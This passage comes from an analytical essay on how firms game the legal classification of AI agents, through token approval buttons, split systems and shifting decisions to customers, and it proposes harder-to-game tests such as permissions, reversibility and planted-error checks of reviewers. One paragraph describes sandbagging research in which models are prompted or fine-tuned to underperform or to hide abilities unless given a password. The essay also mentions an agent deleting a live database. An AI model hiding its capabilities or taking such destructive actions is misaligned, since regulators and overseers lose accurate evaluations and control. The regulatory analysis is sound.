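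The objection applies much more strongly to some tests than to others. Perplexity knew from the start which computers connected to Amazon, since it had designed the system. It could not know that the judges would consider this decisive, but since August other companies have known that. A recruiting vendor likewise knows whether its software can reject people without a recruiter, though it may not know how closely a court will compare it with a spreadsheet. Reliance is the hardest to predict, because it depends on customers. SCHUFA could ask banks how they use its scores, but a bank may not know, and its practice may change when it hires a new head of lending.

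New York City's test is the clearest of the three and the easiest to design around, because the city published its limit on a score's weight and employers can stay below it with a small change to their formula. The test in the SCHUFA case is the least predictable and the hardest to design around. The court looked at what happened to people with low scores, so no comparable change would reliably have protected SCHUFA.

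The importance of this uncertainty also depends on how a cautious firm would respond to it. A vendor that isn't sure whether it is an employer's agent can test its software for bias, which is worth doing anyway because its customers are liable for discrimination even if the vendor is not. A credit agency that isn't sure whether its scores are decisions can prepare an explanation of them, though finding a legal basis for the scoring is harder. In a hacking case, the cautious response is to withdraw the product, and a firm that guesses wrong can face criminal penalties. It makes sense for courts to require clear notice in hacking cases and tolerate more doubt in discrimination and data protection law.

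Published definitions can also be unclear. SB 1106 has four paragraphs about agents but leaves it uncertain whether a chatbot with web search is one. A court at least examines a particular product and can order the vendor to produce the logs.

The people affected have more reason to complain about timing than the firms do. OQ complained to the Hesse commissioner in October 2018 and waited until December 2023 to learn that Article 22 could cover her score. Mobley had been applying for jobs for about seven years when a judge ruled that Workday could be the right company to sue. During that time, both vendors could keep selling their products on the assumption that someone else made the decisions.

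## How firms cross the line, and when it pays

SCHUFA and Workday both told courts that their customers made the decisions. Moving a decision to the customer is one of six steps that can put a product in a class with fewer duties. In the table, "documented" means that the firm is on record as taking the step and claiming the class with fewer duties. "Inferred" means that other facts suggest, but don't prove, that the firm was avoiding duties.

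| Manoeuvre | Case | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Rename the product | Uber said its San Francisco test cars were not autonomous | Documented |
| Disclaim a use | An office agent's terms exclude recruitment, which keeps it out of the EU's high-risk class | Only possible |
| Add a nominal human approver | Uber staff reviewed software's decisions about drivers | Token review documented, motive inferred |
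| Split one system into parts | A vendor sells its hiring assistant in the EU as three separate agents | Only possible |
| Adjust a weight or size to just below a threshold | A New York employer cuts an AI score's weight from 40% to 30% | Inferred at most |
| Move the decision to a customer | SCHUFA and Workday said that banks and employers decide | Defence documented, motive unknown |

A second dispute involving Uber provides the best evidence of a nominal approver. Drivers for Uber and another ride-hailing company, Ola Cabs, sued in Amsterdam over decisions made with opaque algorithms, including fines and dismissals. Uber replied that people had checked the algorithms' decisions, and the first court accepted this. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal disagreed, finding that the reviews were not "much more than a purely symbolic act", according to Fountain Court, a London barristers'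 chambers. It therefore treated the decisions as solely automated under EU data protection law. Eurofound (2023), the EU's agency for working conditions, records that the court also refused to let Uber withhold relevant information as a trade secret. The ruling doesn't establish that Uber added the reviewers to avoid the law, since a company can appoint reviewers to catch mistakes but give them too little time to do it.

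The evidence from New York City is weaker. Two months after the hiring law took effect, Fleischer-Black could find published audit results from only five companies (*NYC AI Audit Law*). By November 2024, Gerchick et al. (2025) had found 44 reports. These covered about 2% of Fortune 500 companies, although an industry report put the share using hiring software above 98%. As with the Cornell students' search, the law may not have required the missing audits. No employer is publicly known to have lowered a score's weight to escape an audit.

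Developers could also try to fall below a capability threshold. Yew and colleagues describe "benchmark shopping", in which a developer reports only the tests that make its model look less capable, and "sandbagging", in which it trains the model to underperform. Researchers have prompted GPT-4 and Claude 3 to do badly on selected tests, and have fine-tuned smaller models to hide abilities unless the prompt contains a password. Nobody has reported an AI developer using such a password to avoid a legal duty, but Volkswagen did something similar when it fitted cars with devices that reduced emissions during testing.

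Firms have passed responsibility to customers under other laws. According to Yew and colleagues, Microsoft argued that schools, not Microsoft, had to tell students what data the company held about them. A customer can also try to keep responsibility with its vendor. Under the EU AI Act, a deployer that substantially modifies a high-risk system takes on the provider's duties. This gives the deployer a reason to adapt the system with prompts instead of further training. Both methods may change the system's behaviour equally, but the deployer can more easily argue that prompts are not a substantial modification.

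Disclaimers and split systems are still hypothetical manoeuvres in the EU because the high-risk duties have not started. Yew and colleagues also expect a technical form of renaming, which they call "reverse AI washing". A firm could have an AI model generate data in advance for an ordinary keyword search program to use. It would then present the whole product as traditional software, although errors in the AI-generated data would still reach the user.

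### Calling simple software an agent

A firm may want its product classified differently for different purposes. Yew and colleagues describe a carmaker that imported vehicles as passenger cars to pay less tax, then removed the rear seats so they would count as light trucks under environmental rules. A software vendor can likewise call its product an agent in advertisements and a tool in its legal documents. *Agent washing* is the practice of calling a chatbot or other simple software an agent to attract buyers.

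The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sued Air AI in August 2025, accusing it of making exaggerated claims. Air AI sold business coaching, support services and licences to resell its products. According to the FTC (2025), it advertised "conversational AI" that could replace human customer service representatives and, with its other services, earn buyers significant sums. The FTC also accused it of misrepresenting how well its services worked and failing to honour refund guarantees. Under a settlement announced in March 2026, Air AI and its operators may no longer sell business opportunities. The FTC set the judgment at $18 million but suspended all but $50,000 because they could not pay the full amount.

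The FTC did not have to define "agent" to bring this case because its charges concerned earnings, refunds and performance. Other vendors that promise software can replace employees should take the case seriously. It poses much less risk to a vendor that calls a scripted chatbot an "agent" but describes its functions accurately.

Macdonald (2026), in *Your customers don't just want an agent. They want agents*, reports a study of 1,014 software buyers in which calling a product an "AI agent" did not increase interest, but describing it as a team of agents increased interest by 6.3 points. If these results carry over to actual sales, a vendor can drop the word "agent" to satisfy its lawyers and lose few customers. A vendor that advertises a team of agents has more to gain, but it also gives regulators evidence that its product is agentic AI under the OECD's definition.

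It is hard to show that a label is false when vendors define it differently. Rijo (2026), in *Shelly Palmer's 4 questions sort real AI agents from rebranded chatbots*, reports that the marketing software company Klaviyo includes human sign-off in its definition of an agent, while Amazon's guide leaves it out. One company could therefore consider a program that waits for approval a genuine agent, while another considers it a rebranded chatbot.

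### The firm's choice as a game

Hardt and colleagues' model of strategic classification can help predict when a manoeuvre pays. In their game, a "Jury" publishes a rule and a "Contestant" responds to it. Here the Jury is a regulator and the Contestant is a firm with a product to classify. The model uses six symbols:

- *X* is the set of possible products, each described by features that the regulator can observe.
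- *D* is a probability distribution over *X*, which gives how common each product is before firms respond to the rule.
- *h* is the correct classification. *h(x)* is 1 if product *x* belongs in the lighter class and −1 if it needs the heavier duties.
- *f* is the published rule, which also gives each product 1 or −1.
- *c(x, y)* is the firm's cost of changing product *x* into product *y*.
- *Δ(x)* is the product that the firm chooses to offer after it has seen the rule.

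The firm chooses Δ(x) to maximize *f(Δ(x)) − c(x, Δ(x))*. Moving from the heavier class (−1) to the lighter one (1) is a gain of 2, so a firm in the heavier class looks for the cheapest change that would move it. It makes the change if the cost is below 2 and otherwise leaves the product alone. The number 2 only sets the unit for costs.

The regulator wants *f(Δ(x))* to equal *h(x)* for as many products as possible, so it has to judge a rule by how well the rule classifies products after firms have responded. Even a rule that classifies today's products perfectly can do badly once firms adapt to it.

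### A token button for €30,000

In an invented example, a vendor sells a hiring assistant that rejects applicants by email. Complying with the rules for the more heavily regulated class would cost the vendor €400,000 a year. It could instead add a button that lets a recruiter approve all the rejections at once, a token check that would cost €30,000 a year. It could also stop the assistant from sending emails, but it would lose €900,000 a year in revenue from customers who want rejections sent automatically.

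One possible rule puts software in the lighter class if a human approves its actions. The other does so only if the software cannot act at all, even with approval. The table gives the vendor's yearly cost for each option.

| Vendor's option | Rule based on human approval | Rule based on the power to act |
|---|---|---|
| Change nothing and comply | €400,000 | €400,000 |
| Add the token button | €30,000 | €430,000 |
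| Remove the power to act | €900,000 | €900,000 |
| Cheapest option | Token button | Comply |

In the model's units, €400,000 equals 2, so the €30,000 button costs 0.15 and removing the product's power to act, at €900,000, costs 4.5. Under the approval rule, the button changes the product's class, so the vendor adds it and saves €370,000. Under the other rule, the button wouldn't change the class, and removing the power to act would cost more than the €400,000 for compliance, so the vendor complies.

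The assistant keeps sending rejections under either rule. Applicants benefit from the rule based on the power to act because it makes the vendor run tests and keep records. A different vendor, whose customers rarely use automatic rejections, might lose only €250,000 by removing the feature, so it would do that rather than pay €400,000 to comply. This rule therefore works somewhat like a €400,000 tax on the power to act, which vendors pay only when the feature is worth more to them.

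Hardt and colleagues tested their approach on spam reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network. A spammer can easily reword a message, but removing a link to harmful software defeats the purpose of sending it. The researchers built the difficulty of such changes into their classifier. It did better than a standard one even when they had estimated the difficulty badly and spammers gamed the system only a little. Similarly, a vendor that removes automatic rejection from its hiring tool defeats the tool's purpose if customers are paying for that feature.

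### Gaming and improvement

Hardt and colleagues measure the regulator's success against each product's original features, so they treat every change a firm makes to reach the lighter class as gaming. This is right for the token button but unfair to a vendor that removes its software's power to reject people, because the changed product may no longer need the heavier duties.

In *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (2019), Miller, Milli and Hardt distinguish improvement from gaming by what a response causes. A response is *improvement* if it causes the outcome the rule-maker cares about to get better, and *gaming* if it changes only the rule's prediction of that outcome. To tell them apart, one has to estimate what the outcome would have been if the same person or firm had made the change.

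The firm's motive doesn't affect this distinction. A vendor that removes autonomy only to save money may still be doing exactly what the legislature wanted. But the answer depends on what the law is meant to achieve, and AI laws often have several aims.

If the legislature wants to prevent software from rejecting anyone before a person has considered the application, removing the software's power to reject is an improvement, provided recruiters start to read the applications. The same change may achieve little if the legislature mainly wants to reduce racial bias. In the experiment by Wilson and colleagues, people largely followed a biased system's recommendations even though it could not act for them. A vendor that makes this change could thus comply fully with the purpose of a law on unsupervised action while gaming a law on discrimination.

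Columbia News Service reported that some employers in New York City stopped using automated hiring tools, even though the city was not enforcing the law. Their decision helped applicants only if the recruiters who took over were fairer than the software. A bias audit can't show whether they were, because it tests only the software.

Later researchers have relaxed the assumption that every change is gaming. *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements* (2026) assumes that the observed relationship between features and outcomes still holds after people change their features. This works for a student who studies harder and learns more, but it could be badly misleading for AI rules. Data from before a law might show that software makes fewer harmful mistakes when a human approves its actions, because the firms that used approvals then did so to catch mistakes. Approval buttons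 that firms add to avoid the law would probably not bring the same benefit.

### Weak enforcement and false accusations

The basic model assumes that a firm's new features always earn it the lighter class. A real regulator may discover that the approvals are fake, or may never check. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (Ebrahimi and Franceschetti, 2026) adds audits to the model, so the cost of faking a feature also includes the probability of detection multiplied by what the firm loses if caught.

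In their example, a loan applicant can earn a credential at a cost of 0.6 or fake a report of their assets at a cost of 0.2. Getting caught leaves the applicant 2 units worse off than getting away with it. If the lender detects 5% of fakes, faking costs 0.2 + 0.05 × 2 = 0.3 on average, so the applicant fakes the report. If the lender detects 40%, faking costs 1.0 on average, so the applicant earns the credential. The applicant and the scoring rule are the same in both cases, so whether people game a feature depends partly on how often someone checks it.

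The hiring vendor's choice changes in the same way. Suppose careful human review of every rejection costs €300,000 a year, and a vendor caught with a token button has to pay the €400,000 compliance cost plus a €600,000 fine. With a 10% chance of detection, the button's expected cost is €30,000 + 0.1 × €1,000,000 = €130,000, so the vendor adds it. With a 30% chance, the expected cost rises to €330,000, so the vendor pays for careful review instead. Without any fine, the regulator would have to catch more than 67.5% of token buttons to make careful review the less expensive choice.

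A regulator could reach the same expected penalty with frequent checks and small fines or with rare checks and huge fines. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti find that firms respond the same way to both, but that the two approaches affect honest parties whom an audit wrongly flags differently. An enforcer that doesn't bear the harm of false accusations prefers rare checks with severe penalties, while one concerned with everyone's welfare prefers frequent checks with small ones. For the same reason, the best level of auditing is the lowest that deters gaming. Some cheating may remain at that level, so a few token buttons would not prove that the audits had failed.

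The model also assumes that the firm understands the rule immediately. In practice, firms try things out and copy their competitors. *When Firms Learn to Game the Rules* (Xufeng He, 2026) simulates markets of 80 firms that learn this way. With vague rules, 36.7% of firms ended up just inside the legal limit. With precise, machine-readable rules, 41.1% did, and an index of harm to consumers rose from 0.175 to 0.202. When the simulated regulator updated its limits in response to harm and clustering, harm fell to 0.194 but the clustering hardly changed. Xufeng He chose the costs and payoffs, so the simulation shows that clear rules could encourage firms to cluster at the limit, not that they do so in any real industry.

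### Reputation, lobbying and honest firms

A firm may turn down a profitable manoeuvre because its customers would object. The token button saves the invented vendor €370,000 a year, so the vendor should drop the idea if a newspaper story about fake approvals would probably cost it more than that in lost business. The model can include this loss in the cost *c*, but a regulator trying to predict the vendor's behaviour would have trouble estimating it. Concern for reputation can also undermine a law. For example, a New York employer might hide a poor bias audit to protect its name.

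A more serious omission is that firms can influence the rule before the regulator publishes it. Suppose 200 vendors face the choice in the example. The rule based on the power to act would cost them €80 million a year in total, and the approval rule €6 million. Persuading legislators to choose the approval rule would save them €74 million a year, almost as much as having no law. Lobbyists therefore have good reason to support regulation that depends on a feature their clients can change cheaply. Supporting it also looks more cooperative than opposing the law outright.

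Definitions often change before they take effect. California's privacy agency narrowed its rules after businesses objected. New York City also changed the scope of its hiring law late in the drafting, according to SHRM, an association for human resources professionals. Late changes alone don't prove that lobbying worked, since legislators also correct real drafting problems. But a study limited to how firms respond to the final text would miss any earlier avoidance.

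A rule that is harder to game can also catch firms that were never trying to game it. Suppose 20 of 100 hiring vendors have customers who carefully review every rejection, the other 80 have customers who review nothing, and only those 80 vendors' products need the heavier duties. Under the approval rule, all 80 add token buttons, so the rule exempts everyone and classifies only 20 products correctly. The rule based on the power to act covers all 100 products and classifies 80 correctly, but it makes the other 20 vendors spend €8 million a year on duties their products don't need.

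If 80 vendors had careful customers and 20 did not, the approval rule would classify more products correctly. A regulator that doesn't know *D*, the mix of products on the market, can't tell which rule would misclassify fewer of them. The model also counts every mistake equally, whereas a legislature might accept making several vendors pay for unnecessary compliance to prevent one vendor from rejecting thousands of applications unread.

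## Criteria that would be harder to game

In the invented hiring example, the rule based on the power to act worked because a vendor could escape it only by giving up a feature that customers paid for. A durable criterion should likewise cost a firm more to fake than to satisfy, once the firm accounts for the chance of getting caught. It also has to track the harm the law is meant to prevent, and outsiders have to be able to check it without relying on the vendor's word.

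Most existing tests fail on at least one count. Training compute has little to do with whether anyone lets an agent spend money. Nobody outside a carmaker can prove that the automation level it claims for a car is wrong, and adding a token approval button is far easier than reviewing decisions carefully. Researchers have begun to measure other features of agents that might make better tests.

### Permissions

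An agent's permissions are what its accounts allow it to do, such as spend from a card, send email from a company address or alter a personnel record. An inspector could list the accounts and work out the most damage the agent could do in a day. For a shopping agent that can make 50 purchases a day of up to €200 each, the figure is €10,000. Other companies also hold some of the records. A bank, for example, has a record of a card's limit, so a vendor could not fake a low limit without the bank's help.

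In *How are AI agents used?*, Stein (2026), of the UK AI Security Institute, measured permissions across a whole market by collecting 177,436 tools that developers had published for agents between November 2024 and February 2026. The study sorts them into tools that read data, tools that analyse it and "action" tools that change something outside the agent. Action tools grew from 27% to 65% of use over the period, measured by downloads. A download doesn't prove that any agent used the tool, so the figures describe the market better than they describe any one product. Stein also tracked payment tools in a trial with the UK's financial authorities.

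Much of the growth came from general-purpose tools that let an agent operate a browser or a whole computer, which are also the easiest way to evade a permissions test. Stein notes that ChatGPT can reach a user's Google Drive through a dedicated tool, through a browser with the user's password, or by running code with an access key. A vendor could remove the dedicated tool and report that its product has no Drive permission. An inspector would have to treat a browser as permission to do anything its logged-in accounts allow. The test also has to apply to the product as the customer has set it up, because customers can add permissions after the sale.

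Reading an agent's code is a poor substitute for checking the permissions on its accounts. *Measuring AI agent autonomy* (Cihon, Stein and colleagues, 2025) tested code inspection, which is inexpensive, and safe because nobody has to run the agent. Three researchers inspected ten applications built with AutoGen, an open-source framework for agents, and rated each as lower, middle or higher on five features, including the actions it can take and how it involves a human. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, their ratings scored 0.64 overall and 0.65 for human involvement. The score for actions was only 0.30, partly because developers add their own tools or combine AutoGen with other frameworks. Code inspection was therefore least reliable for actions, the feature that matters most for permissions.

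A firm with good security already keeps a list of what its software can access. A small company would face a heavier burden if it gives an agent an employee's whole account because a narrower one takes time to set up. It would have duties based on powers its agent never uses. The company could avoid those duties by limiting the account's access, which would also make the agent safer.

Permissions can't show whether an agent does what its user wanted. For example, an assistant with permission to email applicants can still reject the wrong ones. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), based on interviews and surveys of software practitioners, recommends that permission systems separate what an agent may do from what the user asked for.

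### Actions between human checks

Regulators could also count how many actions an agent takes before a person next makes a decision. The most detailed evidence comes from *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026), which analysed nearly a million individual actions by agents belonging to Anthropic's customers, along with complete sessions of the company's own coding agent, Claude Code.

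Anthropic measured how long Claude Code worked before it finished, asked a question or was interrupted. The median was about 45 seconds and hardly changed over several months. But the 99.9th percentile, the length that only one run in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. A rule based on typical runs would have missed this change. A legal test should also count actions rather than time, because a faster model does more in a minute.

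For customers' agents, 73% of actions appeared to have a human in the loop. The share was 87% for the simplest tasks and 67% for complex ones. Claude classified the actions, and Anthropic found that it sometimes reported human involvement where there was none, so the true shares are probably lower. Anthropic also can't reliably count the actions between checks, because it can't reliably link a customer's separate requests into one session. Customers can count them from their own logs. Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy* measured run length and human involvement from Claude Code usage data, so its measurements don't depend on the agent's maker.

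A vendor could lower the count without changing much about what the agent does. If the hiring assistant writes a short program that sends 900 rejections, its log may show one action, so an inspector should count emails sent and records changed. The vendor could also interrupt the agent with prompts that nobody reads. AutoGen's strictest setting asks for human input after every step, but a developer can let the agent continue after a delay if nobody answers. In a system with several agents, one can consult the user while the others work unsupervised.

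Anthropic advises against requiring approval for every action, because this adds friction without necessarily making anyone safer. New users of Claude Code let it approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic takes this as a sign that they had moved from approving actions to monitoring them. Anthropic sells agents, so it benefits from this conclusion, and the results may not hold for users other than programmers, who can test an agent's work more easily than most. Its objection to constant approval still applies to a legal test that counts actions between checks, because honest firms would add prompts to stay under the limit and their staff would learn to click through them.

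### Reversibility

*Toward a Science of Intent* (2026) proposes measuring *rollback success*, the fraction of reversible actions that a firm can undo within a time limit it has declared. An inspector could choose 100 of an agent's recent actions and have the firm undo them in a copy of the system. Adding an approval button wouldn't change the result because, as Safin and Balta point out, approval doesn't make an action easier to undo.

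Some frameworks are easier to game because they make reversibility optional. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) allows an agent at the third level of autonomy to act if a human approves, if the action is reversible, or if there is some other safeguard. A law with this wording would accept a token approval in place of a real ability to undo the action.

Only 0.8% of the actions in Anthropic's study appeared irreversible, such as emailing a customer, but that is still 8,000 in every million. The average is a poor guide to any particular product, because software engineering accounted for nearly half of all actions and programmers can usually restore an earlier version of a file. An agent that sends rejection letters would have a much higher share of irreversible actions.

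Firms would probably argue about what counts as undoing an action. An employer can withdraw a rejection, but by then another applicant may have the job. A vendor could add a "restore application" button and declare every rejection reversible, so the test should be whether the people affected end up where they would have been without the rejection. A vendor could also hold each email for an hour before sending it, which protects applicants only if someone looks at the emails during that hour.

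Backups and holding periods are ordinary business expenses for honest firms. However, a test based only on reversibility would cover many harmless agents, because a €3 parking payment may be as hard to reverse as a €30,000 transfer. Reversibility works better as a test when combined with a size threshold.

### What reviewers catch

Firms can easily calculate how long reviewers take and how often they overrule the software. *Toward a Science of Intent* defines two measures, human seconds per authorised action and how often a review changed the outcome or confirmed that approval was required. Neither measure shows whether the reviewers were right.

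Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of the agent's permission requests. Most requests are harmless, so this figure alone doesn't prove carelessness. The company therefore hired 1,053 testers and, partway through each session, replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

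The testers weren't working on their own projects, and Anthropic published the results to support replacing manual approval with an automated check. Real developers might do better, but even if they caught three times as many dangerous commands, they would still approve most of them.

Firms could easily fake compliance with a legal minimum review time by using a timer that keeps each page open for a minute. A minimum overrule rate would be worse, because reviewers could meet it by rejecting good recommendations at random. It would also penalise firms whose software is rarely wrong. Testing reviewers with planted errors avoids both problems, since it measures what they catch. If an inspector planted 50 errors, reviewers as inattentive as Anthropic's testers would catch about seven, compared with about 25 for reviewers who had an even chance of spotting each one.

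The inspector would have to choose the errors and their timing so that the firm couldn't warn its staff. Honest firms would lose some working time to fake cases, but the cases wouldn't have to be dangerous. Anthropic changed only the text on the testers' screens, and an inspector could similarly add fictional applicants to a hiring system.

Claude Code users also rejected 39% of the agent's plans, compared with 3% of its individual requests. People may reject plans more often because plans involve more choices. But if they also read plans more carefully, a firm could supervise the agent better by approving one plan than by approving 40 commands. A test that counts actions between checks would rate that firm's supervision as weaker, so regulators should give more weight to how well people review than to how often.

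### Measured capability

Capability tests measure the difficulty of the tasks an agent can complete, often by how long the tasks would take a person. Anthropic cites an estimate from the evaluation group METR that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete, with a 50% success rate, tasks that take a person nearly five hours. The 99.9th percentile run in Claude Code lasted about 42 minutes. The first figure is the time a person would need and the second is the time the agent ran, but Anthropic still concludes that customers allow models less independence than the models could handle.

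A capability score indicates what an agent might do if its customer changed the settings. This is useful for regulating a developer whose model runs inside thousands of products, but it can't distinguish between two products that use the same model. To stop developers from holding their scores down, independent evaluators could choose the agent's tools and running time. This would be expensive, so it would make sense for the developer to pay for it once and let its customers rely on the result.

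### What outsiders can find out now

The firm holds nearly all of this evidence, except for some permissions. In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) tried to document 30 widely used agents from public information and correspondence with developers. They looked for 45 facts about each agent, including eight about safety, but didn't test the products. They found no public information for 135 of the 240 safety entries. They gave companies four weeks to correct the entries, and only four of the 30 replied with substantive comments.

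The gaps include facts that a legal test would need. Twenty of the agents had a documented way to pause or stop them, but four that act autonomously had none. Twelve gave users no way to monitor their usage, or only a notice when they reached a limit. A company may have an effective stop button without documenting it, but a regulator couldn't apply most of these criteria using published information alone. It would need a legal right to see logs and settings.

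The index also offers a practical definition of an agent. To qualify, a product had to make at least three tool calls on its own, accept a general goal without step-by-step instructions, choose its own tools and be able to change things on a computer. It also had to handle general tasks in practice, regardless of how its maker advertised it, which is why the index includes Claude Code. An inspector could check all of this in an afternoon, but the definition doesn't distinguish dangerous agents from harmless ones.

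### Legal devices against avoidance

A *presumption* puts a system in the more heavily regulated class unless the firm proves that it belongs elsewhere. This suits agents because the firm has the logs. In New York, an employer is currently protected if it has no records of how much weight its software's score carried. Under a presumption, the employer would have to prove that the score didn't carry the most weight, and would lose without records. However, a small firm may accept duties it doesn't owe because proving its case would cost more than complying. A presumption is also weak if the regulated party judges its own proof, as US federal agencies do with their hiring software.

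*Registers of claimed exemptions* let authorities see who says a law doesn't apply to them. The EU's register omits vendors that deny having any high-risk purpose. A legislature could close this gap by requiring registration from anyone who connects an agent to a payment account or personnel database, whatever they say it is for. Firms might have to update their entries automatically, because the entries would go out of date when customers changed their settings. Gardhouse and colleagues argue more generally that occasional checks don't equip regulators to oversee agents.

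Under an *anti-circumvention clause*, authorities ignore changes that firms make to escape a law. The EU's Digital Markets Act, which covers the largest online platforms, forbids companies to split up their services to stay below its size thresholds. A similar clause could apply to a hiring assistant that its vendor has divided into three agents. The clause should cover changes that leave the product's effects on people the same, whatever the firm's motive, because a change made only to avoid a law can still be a real improvement.

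Legislators can also use *alternative triggers*, so that a law applies when a system meets any one of several conditions. Suppose a vendor could avoid three conditions for €30,000, €100,000 and €300,000, while complying with the law would cost €400,000. If the law covers only systems that meet all three conditions, the vendor can escape it by spending €30,000 to avoid one. If any one condition is enough, the vendor would have to avoid all three for €430,000, so it complies instead. Alternative triggers also reduce the safe harbour that Osmond and Jego expect just below any single level of autonomy. But they cover more harmless products, because each trigger includes some by mistake.

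*Reclassification after an incident* moves a product into the heavier class once it has caused serious harm. The coding agent that deleted a live database would have moved, however its vendor described it. This approach relies on what the product did, but it does not protect the first victim and gives firms a reason to hide incidents. The penalty for hiding one would therefore have to exceed the cost of the extra duties. The new class should also apply to the product's successors, or the vendor could relaunch it under another name.

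### The case for drawing no line

Regulators could also apply existing law to whoever deploys the software, without asking whether it is an agent. The DRCF's *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (30 October 2026) takes this approach. In this joint statement, four UK authorities (the Competition and Markets Authority, the Financial Conduct Authority, the Information Commission and Ofcom, which regulates communications) explain how existing legal frameworks apply to personal AI agents. Under this approach, a company is no less responsible when its software acts without supervision.

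This removes much of the incentive for companies to relabel their systems. If an agent misleads a customer about a refund, the company gains nothing by calling it a tool, adding an approval button or splitting it into two systems.

Liability for harm doesn't determine who must test a product, register it or obtain permission before anything goes wrong. Those duties require a line that firms can identify in advance. Liability also deters firms less when victims don't know that software harmed them, as with rejected job applicants, or when the firm can't afford to pay. It may also be unclear who the deployer is when a consumer uses one company's agent to buy from another.

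The regulators soon encountered the first of these problems. On 16 November, the DRCF (2026) wrote to ministers about what it expects of firms that bring personal agents to market. In the letter, quoted in *Latest Agentic Score* (Loosemore, 2026), the DRCF complained that firms' engagement "has not been consistently early or open". The regulators want to see products before launch, but a general rule that existing law applies doesn't require firms to show them. Loosemore, a specialist in digital government, adds that no senior figure in the UK government has published a position on agents that use public services on citizens' behalf.

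UK financial regulation draws a line based on what an agent does for customers, not how autonomous it is. Companies generally need authorisation before carrying out regulated financial activities, so the regulator has to decide which agents are carrying them out. The FCA's *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), published in late November, sets out expectations for firms, technology providers and social media platforms. According to Business Quarter's *FCA sets expectations for agentic AI* (2026), technology companies could come under financial regulation as their agents become able to arrange borrowing, facilitate payments and make investment decisions for consumers.

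MLex's *Challenges linked to agentic AI outpace existing oversight, say UK regulators* (2026) reports that some firms wanted outcome-based rules tied to different levels of autonomy. Such rules would make firms' duties easier to predict, but would also restore the incentive to choose a convenient level.

### A sample test

The test below combines the more promising criteria. Its numbers are invented. A system would carry the heavier duties if, as its customer has set it up, at least one of these is true:

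1. It can spend or commit more than €1,000 a day, counting every account it can reach.
2. It can make more than 20 changes a day that its deployer couldn't undo within 24 hours, leaving everyone affected where they were before.
3. It scores, ranks or rejects people for a job, a loan, housing or a public benefit.

Actions that a person approves don't count towards the first two triggers, provided the reviewers stop at least half of the errors an outside tester plants. Linked systems count as one system, and access to a browser or shell counts as every permission it opens. A firm that claims to fall outside the test must register its agent's permissions and prove the claim if challenged. After a serious incident, the system is subject to the heavier duties until the regulator agrees to lift them.

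| Product | Result | Cheapest way out | Does the change help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring screener that ranks applicants | Heavier duties (trigger 3) | Replace scores with written summaries | Only if the summaries don't imply a ranking |
| Coding agent in a sandbox | Lighter duties | None needed | Not applicable |
| Coding agent that releases payment software | Heavier duties (triggers 1 and 2) | Use reviewers who pass the planted-error test | Yes |
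| Shopping agent with a €5,000 daily limit | Heavier duties (trigger 1) | Cut the limit to €999 | Partly |

The hiring screener is covered even if it never sends an email, because biased rankings can do harm through the people who follow them. Its vendor might replace the scores with summaries that call one applicant "outstanding" and another "adequate". An inspector could detect this by giving the summaries to several people and checking whether they choose the same applicants. But the test would probably miss the haulage manager who pastes forty applications into an ordinary chatbot. The third trigger applies to that use, but the manager is unlikely to register it and the applicants won't know about it.

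The payment agent's vendor can't rely on an approval button, since reviewers who performed like Anthropic's testers would fail. The test is harder on a freelance programmer whose coding agent runs on her own laptop, where it could use her saved passwords. Even if she only wants it to edit a website, she would owe the heavier duties until she moved the agent to a sandbox or a separate account. Many programmers would be in her position, so the law would need to give them simple instructions for doing this.

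The shopping agent's vendor would choose a limit just below €1,000. That protects each customer from a larger loss, but if a million customers use the agent, a faulty update could still spend €999 million in a day. Stein warns that a failure in one widely used model can spread to every agent built on it. A rule that added up the limits across all customers would address this, but it would also cover any popular agent that can spend a few euros per customer.

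The test also can't detect an agent that stays within its limit but steers customers towards products that earn its vendor a commission. Permissions, reversibility and planted errors measure how much damage an agent could do or whether someone would stop it, not whose interests it serves. For protection against such steering, customers would have to rely on the kind of consumer law the UK regulators want to apply.
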